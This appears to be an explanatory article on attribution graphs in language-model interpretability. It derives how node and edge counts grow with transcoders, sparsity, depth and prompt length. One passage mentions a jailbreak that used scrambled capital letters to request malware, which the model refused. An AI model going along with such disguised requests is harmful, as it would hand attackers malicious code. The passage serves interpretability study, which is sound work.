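# How the node and edge counts of attribution graphs grow as language models get larger and deeper

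## What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph maps how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, learned units that often match a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital". Each edge is an arrow with a number giving the direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method and applied it to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) then introduced an open-source library that makes these graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Attribution graphs are also called "feature circuits" or "transcoder circuits".

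Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Measuring how that number changes from a small model to a large one requires first deciding what counts as a node and what counts as an edge, and some of those decisions are not obvious.

### The model underneath

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called the token's *embedding*. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the stream.

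A typical layer has two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP works on each position separately. It passes the vector there through a wide row of simple units called *neurons* and adds the result back to the vector. Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several *heads* computes an attention pattern, which sets how strongly each position draws on itself and each earlier position. The head then copies over a transformed version of the vectors at those positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

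Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for the individual words feed features for saying each word's first letter, which feed features for saying "DAG".

### Features in place of neurons

Hanna and colleagues give two reasons not to use a model's neurons as nodes. First, a single neuron tends to fire in response to many concepts, a property called *polysemanticity*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons. Second, neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is firing. The second problem is worse for node counts, because if nearly every neuron has a non-zero value on every token, then nearly every neuron is a node.

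A sparse dictionary deals with both problems. Researchers train a separate network whose units, called features, far outnumber the dimensions of the vector it reads, often by a factor of 32 or more. They train it to keep almost all of them at zero on any given input. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, on the order of a hundred features are active at a token position, out of dictionaries that contain millions.

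The case against neurons looks weaker now than in early 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common type of dictionary, and traced circuits on the neurons directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons.

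A graph built on features is still valid, but features are only one choice of unit. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their procedure also runs on raw neurons. A neuron graph and a feature graph of the same model on the same prompt will generally have different numbers of nodes, so their counts are not directly comparable.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

These dictionaries are *transcoders*. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

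The simpler design is the *per-layer transcoder* (PLT), one for each MLP. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as two equations, one to encode and one to decode:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the predicted output, and $f$ is a function that never outputs negative values. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one feature's activation, and most entries are zero. Every feature has an *encoder vector* (its row of $W_{enc}$), which determines which inputs activate it, and a *decoder vector* (its column of $W_{dec}$), which it contributes to the output when active.

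Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Its features also read the residual stream at one layer, but they help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell})$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

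$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. The reconstruction at layer 5, for example, is the sum of contributions from the active features of layers 1 to 5. Training minimises the reconstruction error across all layers plus a penalty that keeps activations sparse.

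Keeping only the term where $\ell' = \ell$ gives a per-layer transcoder, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats the per-layer kind as a degenerate case of the cross-layer kind. The first layer of 18L has no MLP, so its cross-layer transcoder has 17 layers and, by the formula, 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices (calculated here, not reported by Ameisen and colleagues). Per-layer transcoders would need 17. Both kinds need 17 encoder matrices. A cross-layer feature has many decoder vectors but only one encoder vector and one activation per position, and the counting below depends on this.

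The main Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs come from a CLT, while Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs for Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues call a model in which every MLP is swapped for its transcoder reconstruction a *replacement model*. It is a rough copy of the original. With their largest dictionary for 18L, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Small reconstruction errors at one layer disturb the next, and they accumulate.

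For each prompt, researchers build a more exact model called the *local replacement model*. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. Then they replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an *error term*, which is whatever the reconstruction missed at that layer and position. Finally, they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps (which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next component uses it) at their recorded values. The outputs match the original model exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms and frozen values are specific to it.

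The freezing is there to make the effects between features linear. Between an early feature and a later one, an ordinary transformer has three sources of nonlinearity:

- The MLPs. The transcoder features stand in for these, so the path between two features no longer runs through any MLP neurons.
- The computation of attention patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, a head just multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight, and adds the result at another position.
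- The division in the normalisation steps. With the denominator fixed, this is multiplication by a constant.

Apart from each feature's own activation function, the remaining computation is a chain of fixed matrix multiplications and additions, which is linear. The exact statements below therefore concern a feature's *pre-activation*, its value before that function applies.

The local replacement model and the original model can give identical outputs on a prompt and still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the changes were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A node count measures the local replacement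 model, so it is informative about the original only to the extent that the two work alike.

### Four types of node

| Node type | One node for each | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | feature active at a given token position | yes | yes |
| Embedding | token of the prompt | yes | no |
| Error | layer and token position | yes | no |
| Output | candidate next token included in the graph | no | yes |

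The number of output nodes is partly up to the user. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer.

Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph accounts for them, so a graph can have many nodes and still explain very little. Ameisen and colleagues tried a jailbreak prompt that used scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

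Inactive features get no node. This usually helps, because a dictionary holds millions of features, but it hides some mechanisms. In their work on hallucination, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. A suppressed feature is inactive, so the graph omits it by default, even when its inactivity is crucial to the mechanism.

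Edges are also directed, running from earlier layers to later ones and from a token position to the same position or a later one. Two features at the same layer never share an edge, even at different positions, because a feature's output only becomes available after its layer's MLP. The graph therefore has no loops.

### What an edge measures

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight as

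$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the *virtual weight* between the two. You won't find the virtual weight stored anywhere in the model. It comes from adding up every linear route by which the source's output can reach the target's encoder:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\,\ell \to c_t,\,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

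The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and token position $c_t$. The Jacobian matrix $J$ combines all the paths through the frozen model from source to target, both directly up the residual stream and across token positions through attention heads. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives as the source's decoder vector times the frozen Jacobian times the target's encoder vector.

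In an example with invented numbers, features P and Q sit in early layers and feature R sits in a later one. P has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight to R of 0.5, so the edge from P to R is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Q has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight to R of −0.2, so its edge is −0.6. If nothing else feeds R, its pre-activation is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. This is above R's JumpReLU threshold of 1, so R is active, with an activation of 1.4. If P's activation doubles, its edge doubles to 4 and R's pre-activation rises to 3.4, because the edges add with no interaction terms.

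In a real graph, R would also have edges from embedding nodes and error nodes, and the sum only comes out right if you include them:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

(The formula as printed in *Circuit Tracing* has $w$ where this one has $A$, but the sentence around it describes a sum of incoming edges, which has to mean $A$. If the transcoder has bias terms, as in the equations of Hanna and Ameisen, there is also a constant to add.)

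The software computes the edges one target node at a time. A single backward pass through the frozen model gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target, and repeating this for every feature node and output node gives all the edges.

### Two counting rules

A feature active at two positions in the prompt is represented by two nodes. For example, if the word "digital" appears twice and the same feature fires both times, each node has its own activation and edges. The node count is therefore a count of (feature, position) pairs, which can be much larger than the number of distinct features. It also depends on the length of the prompt, even when the model and dictionary stay the same.

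**A cross-layer feature has at most one edge to any given target.** A feature at layer 1 that writes to its own layer and every later one affects a target at layer 12 through eleven decoder vectors, those for layers 1 to 11. The formula above adds their contributions into one number, so there is one edge. There is also only one edge however many attention heads carry information from the source to the target. A deeper model gives a cross-layer feature more layers to write to, but it does not add edges between the same two nodes.

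Counting boxes in the published diagrams can also be misleading, because the diagrams drastically simplify the underlying graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually draw *supernodes*, boxes into which they have manually grouped features with similar roles. In the acronym graph, one box for "Digital" contains three features, and another, for saying a "D", contains six.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes the information that attention carries from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the source position. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly contributes to the attention patterns, a contribution their method cannot detect.

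Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the most important step in a computation. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Sally". The graph connects features for the earlier "Sally" directly to the "Sally" output. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came after a matching "Aunt", since that step happens in the attention pattern. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking the correct option but didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

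An attribution graph leaves out how attention scores are computed, so its size does not measure the whole computation. A graph may be small because most of the computation happened in attention. Explaining the scores as well would mean considering pairs of features, because each score depends on both the position attending and the position attended to. Ameisen and colleagues warn of a "quadratic explosion in complexity".

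Some newer methods also explain attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built Complete Replacement Models, which make both attention and the MLPs interpretable. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, graphs from these models have an additional type of node for attention, and the site can generate them for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The node counts of these graphs include attention nodes, so they can't be compared directly with the counts for MLP-only graphs.

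## What sets the number of nodes

A feature gets a separate node at every token position where it is active, so the number of feature nodes depends on how many features are active per token and how many tokens the prompt has. The average number of features active per token is called *L0*. Some researchers report L0 for a single layer and others report the total across all layers, which in a 40-layer model would be about 40 times as large.

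Adding up the L0 of every layer and multiplying by the number of tokens gives the expected number of feature nodes. There is also one error node for each layer and position, one embedding node for each token, and a handful of output nodes. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ MLP layers, the total (derived here from the definitions of the node types) is

$$N \approx T\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} k_\ell + L + 1\right) + K$$

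where $k_\ell$ is the L0 of layer $\ell$ and $K$ is the number of output nodes. The formula is approximate because L0 is an average over a large sample of text, and any one prompt can have more or fewer active features.

### A ten-token prompt

The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L has 10 million features and an L0 of 88. For a ten-token prompt with five output nodes, the formula gives these counts (calculated here):

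| Node type | Calculation | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 10 tokens × 88 | 880 |
| Error | 10 tokens × 17 MLP layers | 170 |
| Embedding | 10 tokens × 1 | 10 |
| Output | assumed | 5 |
| Total | | 1,065 |

With twenty tokens the total would be 2,125, almost exactly double.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an L0 of 235, so the same ten tokens would give about 2,350 feature nodes. Each layer would add ten error nodes, but Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Haiku has, so the total number of error nodes is unknown.

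The number of error nodes does not depend on the size of the errors. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18L dictionary and 21.7% for the Haiku dictionary. A better dictionary would shrink the error at each layer and position, but the graph would still have a node for each error.

### Are 88 and 235 totals over all layers?

The calculation above assumes that the L0 figures are totals across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues define L0 as the average number of features active per input token, which doesn't quite settle whether they are. But it is hard to believe that 88 is the figure for each layer, because 18L would then have 17 × 88 = 1,496 active features per token position, not the hundred or so that they describe.

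Open cross-layer transcoders provide a second check on whether 88 is a total across layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured an L0 of 9 active features per token for Google's Gemma-2 2B and 7 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, each at a single layer two thirds of the way through the model. If 88 is a total, 18L has about 5 active features per layer, which is in the same range. If 88 is a per-layer count, Anthropic's dictionary is around ten times denser than the open ones.

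### L0 is partly a choice

The number of active features depends on the model and also on how researchers train the dictionary. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use in training has this form:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert \mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$N_f$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lVert \mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. Researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about $\lambda$. The total penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features, summed over layers. With a higher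 $\lambda$, a feature must reduce reconstruction error more to offset its penalty, so L0 falls and the error rises.

Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, because preliminary tests suggested that this gave interpretable graphs in their interface. For 18L, they used the same penalty for every dictionary from 300,000 to 10 million features, and L0 stayed roughly fixed while the reconstruction error fell. For Haiku, they found that L0 rose with dictionary size with a fixed penalty, so they raised the penalty, and L0 then fell as the dictionaries grew.

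The length of training also affects the number of nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that L0 for its Llama 3.2 1B dictionary dropped below 100 a third of the way through training and kept falling. If training had stopped earlier, the same model would have had larger graphs.

Comparing 88 with 235 doesn't show how much of the rise is due to Haiku being a more capable model than 18L, because the dictionaries also differ in size, in how Ameisen and colleagues set the penalty, and in training data. The 18L dictionary was trained on pretraining text, and the Haiku dictionary on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. A high enough penalty could presumably have brought Haiku down to 88, but the reconstruction would have been worse.

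The reconstruction errors suggest that Haiku needs more active features per token than 18L for the same accuracy. Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as 18L's, with 2.7 times as many active per token, yet its error is almost twice as high. Lowering that error to 18L's 11.5% with the same 30 million features would probably take an L0 well above the current 235, but how far above is unknown.

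### Adding layers

The effect of depth on the node count depends on the kind of transcoder. If per-layer transcoders have an L0 of 50 at every layer, a 20-layer model has 1,000 feature nodes per token and a 40-layer model has 2,000. The count is proportional to depth, even if each layer of the deeper model is no more complicated.

Now suppose they train cross-layer transcoders on the same two models and adjust the penalty until the total L0 is 200. Both models then have 200 feature nodes per token, and only the error nodes have to increase, from 20 per token in the shallower model to 40 in the deeper one. Error nodes could become a large share of the graph in a very deep model. With the same target, a 100-layer model would have 100 error nodes per token, or one for every two feature nodes.

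A cross-layer transcoder can use fewer active features because one of its features can replace similar features at several layers. Draye and colleagues attribute part of the redundancy in attribution graphs to these repeated features, each of which has its own node. But if the extra layers of a deeper model perform new computations and the total stays fixed at 200 features, those features will describe the model with a larger error.

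The table below shows the contrast in open models. The L0 values and layer counts come from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who again measured L0 at a single layer, two thirds of the way through each model. The last column is the product of the two, calculated here on the assumption that the measured layer is typical.

| Model | Transcoder | Layers | L0 at one layer | Estimated feature nodes per token |
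|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | per-layer | 26 | 45 | 1,200 |
| Gemma 3 4B | per-layer | 34 | 47 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 3 12B | per-layer | 48 | 47 | 2,300 |
| Gemma 3 27B | per-layer | 62 | 41 | 2,500 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | per-layer | 28 | 19 | 530 |
| Qwen-3 4B | per-layer | 36 | 35 | 1,300 |
| Qwen-3 8B | per-layer | 36 | 44 | 1,600 |
| Qwen-3 14B | per-layer | 40 | 56 | 2,200 |
| Gemma-2 2B | cross-layer | 26 | 9 | 230 |
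| Llama 3.2 1B | cross-layer | 16 | 7 | 110 |

The Gemma 3 transcoders are close to the case of a fixed L0 per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released them as part of a suite covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. From the 1B model to the 27B model, L0 at the measured layer barely changes. The estimated node count rises 2.2-fold, close to the 2.4-fold increase in depth and far below the 27-fold increase in parameters.

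However, the suite also includes a less sparse version. On Gemma 3 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an L0 of 148 for this version, compared with 45 for the version in the table, with the same number of features in the dictionary. Over 26 layers, an L0 of 148 gives about 3,800 feature nodes per token. The choice of version alone would then give the smallest model in the table a larger graph than the 27B model.

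The Qwen-3 figures are harder to interpret. From the 1.7B model to the 14B model, the estimated node count grows 4.2-fold, while depth grows only 1.4-fold. Most of the growth comes from L0 at the measured layer, which almost triples. Each layer of a larger Qwen model may use more features at once, but the increase could also come from training choices, because the sparsity setting varied across the family. *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, mwhanna's collection on Hugging Face, labels the transcoder sets for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 14B models "lowl0" but not those for the 4B and 8B models.

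The two kinds of transcoder can be compared on one model, Gemma-2 2B. Google's earlier release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), included a set of per-layer transcoders only for this model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used versions of these with an L0 near 100 per layer. The values for the first nine layers range from 70 to 115, with an average of 93. If the other 17 layers are similar, the model has about 2,400 feature nodes per token (calculated here). The cross-layer transcoder in the table gives 230. The counts differ tenfold on the same model, although the two dictionaries may not reconstruct the MLPs equally well.

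The single-layer estimates are rough. The densest of those nine layers has 64% more active features than the sparsest, so multiplying one layer's L0 by the number of layers could easily give a total that is off by a quarter.

### A larger dictionary does not mean a larger graph

These node counts are far smaller than the dictionary sizes. Haiku's largest dictionary has 30 million features, but only about 2,350 feature nodes appear on a ten-token prompt. About one feature in 128,000 is active at any one token (calculated here).

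L0 and the number of features per layer can also vary independently. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the Qwen-3 transcoders all have 163,840 features per layer, yet L0 at the measured layer ranges from 19 to 56. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two sets of transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and found an L0 of 52 with about 32,000 features per layer and 53 with about 131,000. These are *TopK* transcoders, which keep a set number of the largest activations at each token and zero the rest, so the researchers who train them choose L0 more or less directly.

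Many dictionary features may never appear in a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured one layer of Gemma 3 12B and found that only 63% of the dictionary's 262,000 features fired at least once on their sample of web text.

A larger dictionary offers a wider choice of features, some of them more specific. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature in Haiku that was active on each of twelve prompts the model completes with "during". They found none, and individual features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary may therefore change which features appear in the graph without increasing their number.

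### When software limits the count

The formula gives the number of available nodes, but researchers don't always include them all. In their study of Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

Even a short prompt can reach this limit. One of their prompts defines a therapist in a full sentence and then breaks off after "Someone who heals sick pets is". It has 19 tokens, counting one for each word and one for the full stop. If their transcoders are as sparse as the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, Qwen-3 1.7B would have about 10,000 active features on this prompt and Qwen-3 14B about 43,000 (calculated here). Both are over the limit, so both graphs would have exactly 7,500 feature nodes despite the fourfold difference in active features.

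## How the number of edges follows from the number of nodes

Hanna and Ameisen's cap on features saves memory mainly by limiting the number of edges. The library from Hanna and colleagues stores a graph as an *adjacency matrix*, a square table with a row and a column for every node, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of entries. Each entry is the direct effect of one node on another. Many entries must be zero because edges never run to an earlier layer or an earlier token. The number of edges is the number of entries that can be non-zero.

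The derivation below and the edge counts that follow from it are calculations made here, not published figures.

### Counting the possible edges

A toy graph with three layers, two tokens, and two active features at every layer and position has 12 feature nodes. Each edge must go from an earlier layer to a later one, which allows three pairs of layers (1 to 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3). The source must also be at the same position as the target or an earlier one, which allows three pairs of positions (first to first, first to second, and second to second). Any pair of layers can go with any pair of positions, which makes nine combinations. In each one, two source features can each connect to two target features, giving four edges per combination and 36 in total.

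Now let there be $n$ active features at every layer and position, $L$ layers with transcoder features, and $T$ tokens. The graph has $N = nLT$ feature nodes, and the same counting gives

$$E = n^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Replacing $n$ with $N/(LT)$ turns this into a formula in terms of the node count:

$$E = \frac{N^2}{4}\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

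For the toy graph, that is 144/4 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 36, as before.

The factor of one quarter comes from the two ordering rules. If you pick two features at random, the first has about a one in two chance of being in an earlier layer than the second, and about the same chance of being at an earlier position. Both are true about a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of the $N^2$ ordered pairs can have an edge. The two brackets correct for ties. Features in the same layer can't share an edge, which lowers the count slightly, while features at the same position can, which raises it slightly.

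**The number of edges therefore grows as the square of the number of feature nodes.** For a fixed number of feature nodes, depth has very little effect. Going from 17 layers to 34 raises the depth factor $(1 - 1/L)$ only from 0.94 to 0.97, and the factor is always below 1.

### Why nearly every possible edge exists

The formula counts the pairs of features that could have an edge. Most of those pairs appear to have nonzero weights, so the formula should not greatly overestimate the number of edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as a "very large fully connected neural network", and the definition of an edge supports this description.

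When two features are at the same position, the source feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream, and the target feature's input is the dot product of that stream with its encoder vector. The source's contribution to this dot product is zero only if what it adds is exactly perpendicular to the encoder vector. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, but they are very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular.

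The effect has to pass through attention heads to get from one position to another. An ordinary head computes its attention pattern with the softmax function, which gives some weight, however small, to every position the head can see. So every position has a path to every later one through every head in the layers between.

The estimate of $N^2/4$ edges would not hold for a model whose heads ignore most positions completely. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining the small model GPT-2 until only 0.22% of its attention links were non-zero, with almost no loss in prediction quality. In one example, the connection from features for "large" to the output "small" ran mostly through five heads in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. GPT-2 of this size has 144 heads, so 0.22% means an average of about one open head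 for every three pairs of positions. A closed link contributes exactly zero to an edge, so many features at different positions would presumably have no edge between them, and $N^2/4$ would be far too high.

In ordinary models, nearly all possible edges exist, but most of them have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections that 1,000 of 18L's features make through the residual stream and found that "a large mass of small weights" dominated. Any count of edges therefore depends on the smallest weight it includes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge with a weight smaller than a constant $\epsilon$, so a larger $\epsilon$ would give a smaller count for the same model and prompt. The counts here include every edge with a non-zero weight.

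### Ten tokens in 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku

With an L0 of 88, summed over 17 transcoder layers, 18L has 880 feature nodes on a ten-token prompt. The number of feature-to-feature edges is

$$\frac{880^2}{4} \times \frac{16}{17} \times \frac{11}{10} \approx 200{,}000$$

Haiku, with an L0 of 235, has 2,350 feature nodes on the same number of tokens. Its depth is undisclosed but makes little difference to the edge count, which would be 1.44 million with 20 layers and 1.50 million with 100.

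From 18L to Haiku, feature nodes rise 2.7-fold and edges rise about 7-fold. In both graphs, a little over half of all pairs of features share an edge, so Haiku's features are not more densely connected. Edges rise faster than nodes because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and 2.7 squared is about 7. Retraining the 18L dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty, until its L0 reached 235, would produce the same increase without any change to the model.

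### Doubling the depth

If each layer has 20 active features per token regardless of the model's depth, going from 18 layers to 36 doubles the feature nodes and roughly quadruples the edges. If the total number of features stays fixed instead, as it can with a cross-layer transcoder, the edges barely increase. The table shows both cases for a ten-token prompt, along with the two Anthropic models.

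| Graph | Layers | Feature nodes | Feature-to-feature edges | Edges per feature node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 17 | 880 | 200,000 | 230 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | undisclosed | 2,350 | 1.4–1.5 million | 610–640 |
| 20 features per layer | 18 | 3,600 | 3.4 million | 940 |
| 20 features per layer, depth doubled | 36 | 7,200 | 13.9 million | 1,930 |
| Same total, depth doubled | 36 | 3,600 | 3.5 million | 960 |

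In the fourth row, the number of edges grows faster than the number of features because there are more features. In the last row, where only the depth changes, the number of edges increases by 3%.

The choice of dictionary can affect the edge count far more than that. For Gemma-2 2B, the per-layer transcoders have an estimated 2,400 active features per token and the cross-layer transcoder has 230. On ten tokens, the per-layer transcoders give about 150 million edges and the cross-layer transcoder gives about 1.4 million, so about ten times as many nodes produce about a hundred times as many edges in the same model.

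### Real features are not evenly spread

The formula assumes the same number of active features at every layer and position, but in real dictionaries the number varies. In a joint review of circuit tracing on the Neuronpedia site, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that when they trained cross-layer transcoders, the number of active features per layer generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. A TopK transcoder forces an equal number everywhere if it selects features separately in each layer, but not if it selects them across all layers at once.

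How far off does this make the formula? If layer $\ell$ has $k_\ell$ active features at each position and the total per position is $k$, the number of edges from one position to another (or to itself) is

$$\sum_{i<j} k_i k_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(k^2 - \sum_{\ell} k_\ell^2\right)$$

The sum of squares is smallest when every layer has the same number of features, so an even spread gives the most edges. An uneven spread gives only slightly fewer. For example, if the 88 active features in 18L were spread across its transcoder layers, from first to last, as 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 8, 4 and 2, there would be about 197,000 edges on ten tokens instead of 200,000. Packing them into eight layers, with eleven in each, would still give 186,000.

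When some tokens have more active features than others, the number of edges instead goes up, because features at the same position can always connect if their layers differ. If one of the ten tokens had 160 active features and the other nine had 80 each, there would be less than 1% more edges than if the same total were spread evenly.

The formula could be off by more if features at early positions were mostly in early layers and those at late positions mostly in late layers, because nearly every pair would then satisfy both ordering rules. Two features can share at most one edge, so the count can't exceed $N(N-1)/2$, about twice what the formula gives. For 880 features, the maximum is about 387,000 edges.

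### Adding the other nodes

Error nodes and embeddings also send edges to features, and all three send edges to the outputs. With 17 transcoder layers there are 136 pairs of layers, and with ten tokens there are 55 pairs of positions. For 18L with five output nodes, the full count is:

| Type of edge | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to feature | 5.18² × 136 × 55 | 200,400 |
| Error to feature | 5.18 × 136 × 55 | 38,700 |
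| Embedding to feature | 88 × 55 | 4,800 |
| Any node to output | 5 × 1,004 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 249,000 |

Here 5.18 is the number of active features per layer and token (88 divided by 17). The last calculation uses 1,004 of the 1,060 source nodes because the other 56 have no path to the output. A feature or error node in the final layer can affect the output only from the final position, since no attention layer remains to carry its effect from one position to another.

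Each layer and position has one error node and $n$ features, so there are $1/n$ as many error-to-feature edges as feature-to-feature edges. This ratio is about one fifth in 18L and would be one twentieth if $n$ were 20.

At a fixed feature count, depth hardly affects the number of edges, except for those from error nodes. Spreading the same features over more layers leaves fewer features at each layer, but every layer still has an error node. The number of error-to-feature edges is $N(L-1)(T+1)/4$, which grows almost in proportion to depth. Haiku's ten-token graph would have about 1.6 million edges of all types with 20 layers and about 1.9 million with 60. Nearly all of the difference comes from error nodes, so a deeper model can gain edges that don't help explain where its features come from.

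These totals fit Ameisen and colleagues' remark that edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. Haiku passes one million within ten tokens, while 18L would pass one million at 21 tokens and two million at 30. This agreement is further evidence that the L0 of 88 is a total over all layers. If it were the figure for each layer, 18L would have about 58 million feature-to-feature edges on a ten-token prompt, and "millions" would be an odd description.

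### Longer prompts and limits on memory

The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the prompt length. Going from ten tokens to twenty doubles the number of features in an 18L graph and raises the number of feature-to-feature edges from 200,000 to 765,000. The average feature in the longer graph has nearly twice as many edges, even though the model and dictionary are the same. Comparing edges per node between two models therefore means little unless the prompts have the same number of tokens.

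Computing time grows more slowly than the number of edges. Each target takes one backward pass, so Ameisen and colleagues describe computing time as linear in the number of active features. Finding the 249,000 edges of the ten-token 18L graph takes 885 passes. Storage is harder to limit. Hanna and colleagues warn that the adjacency matrix becomes "prohibitively large" on long inputs, so their library lets users cap the number of features.

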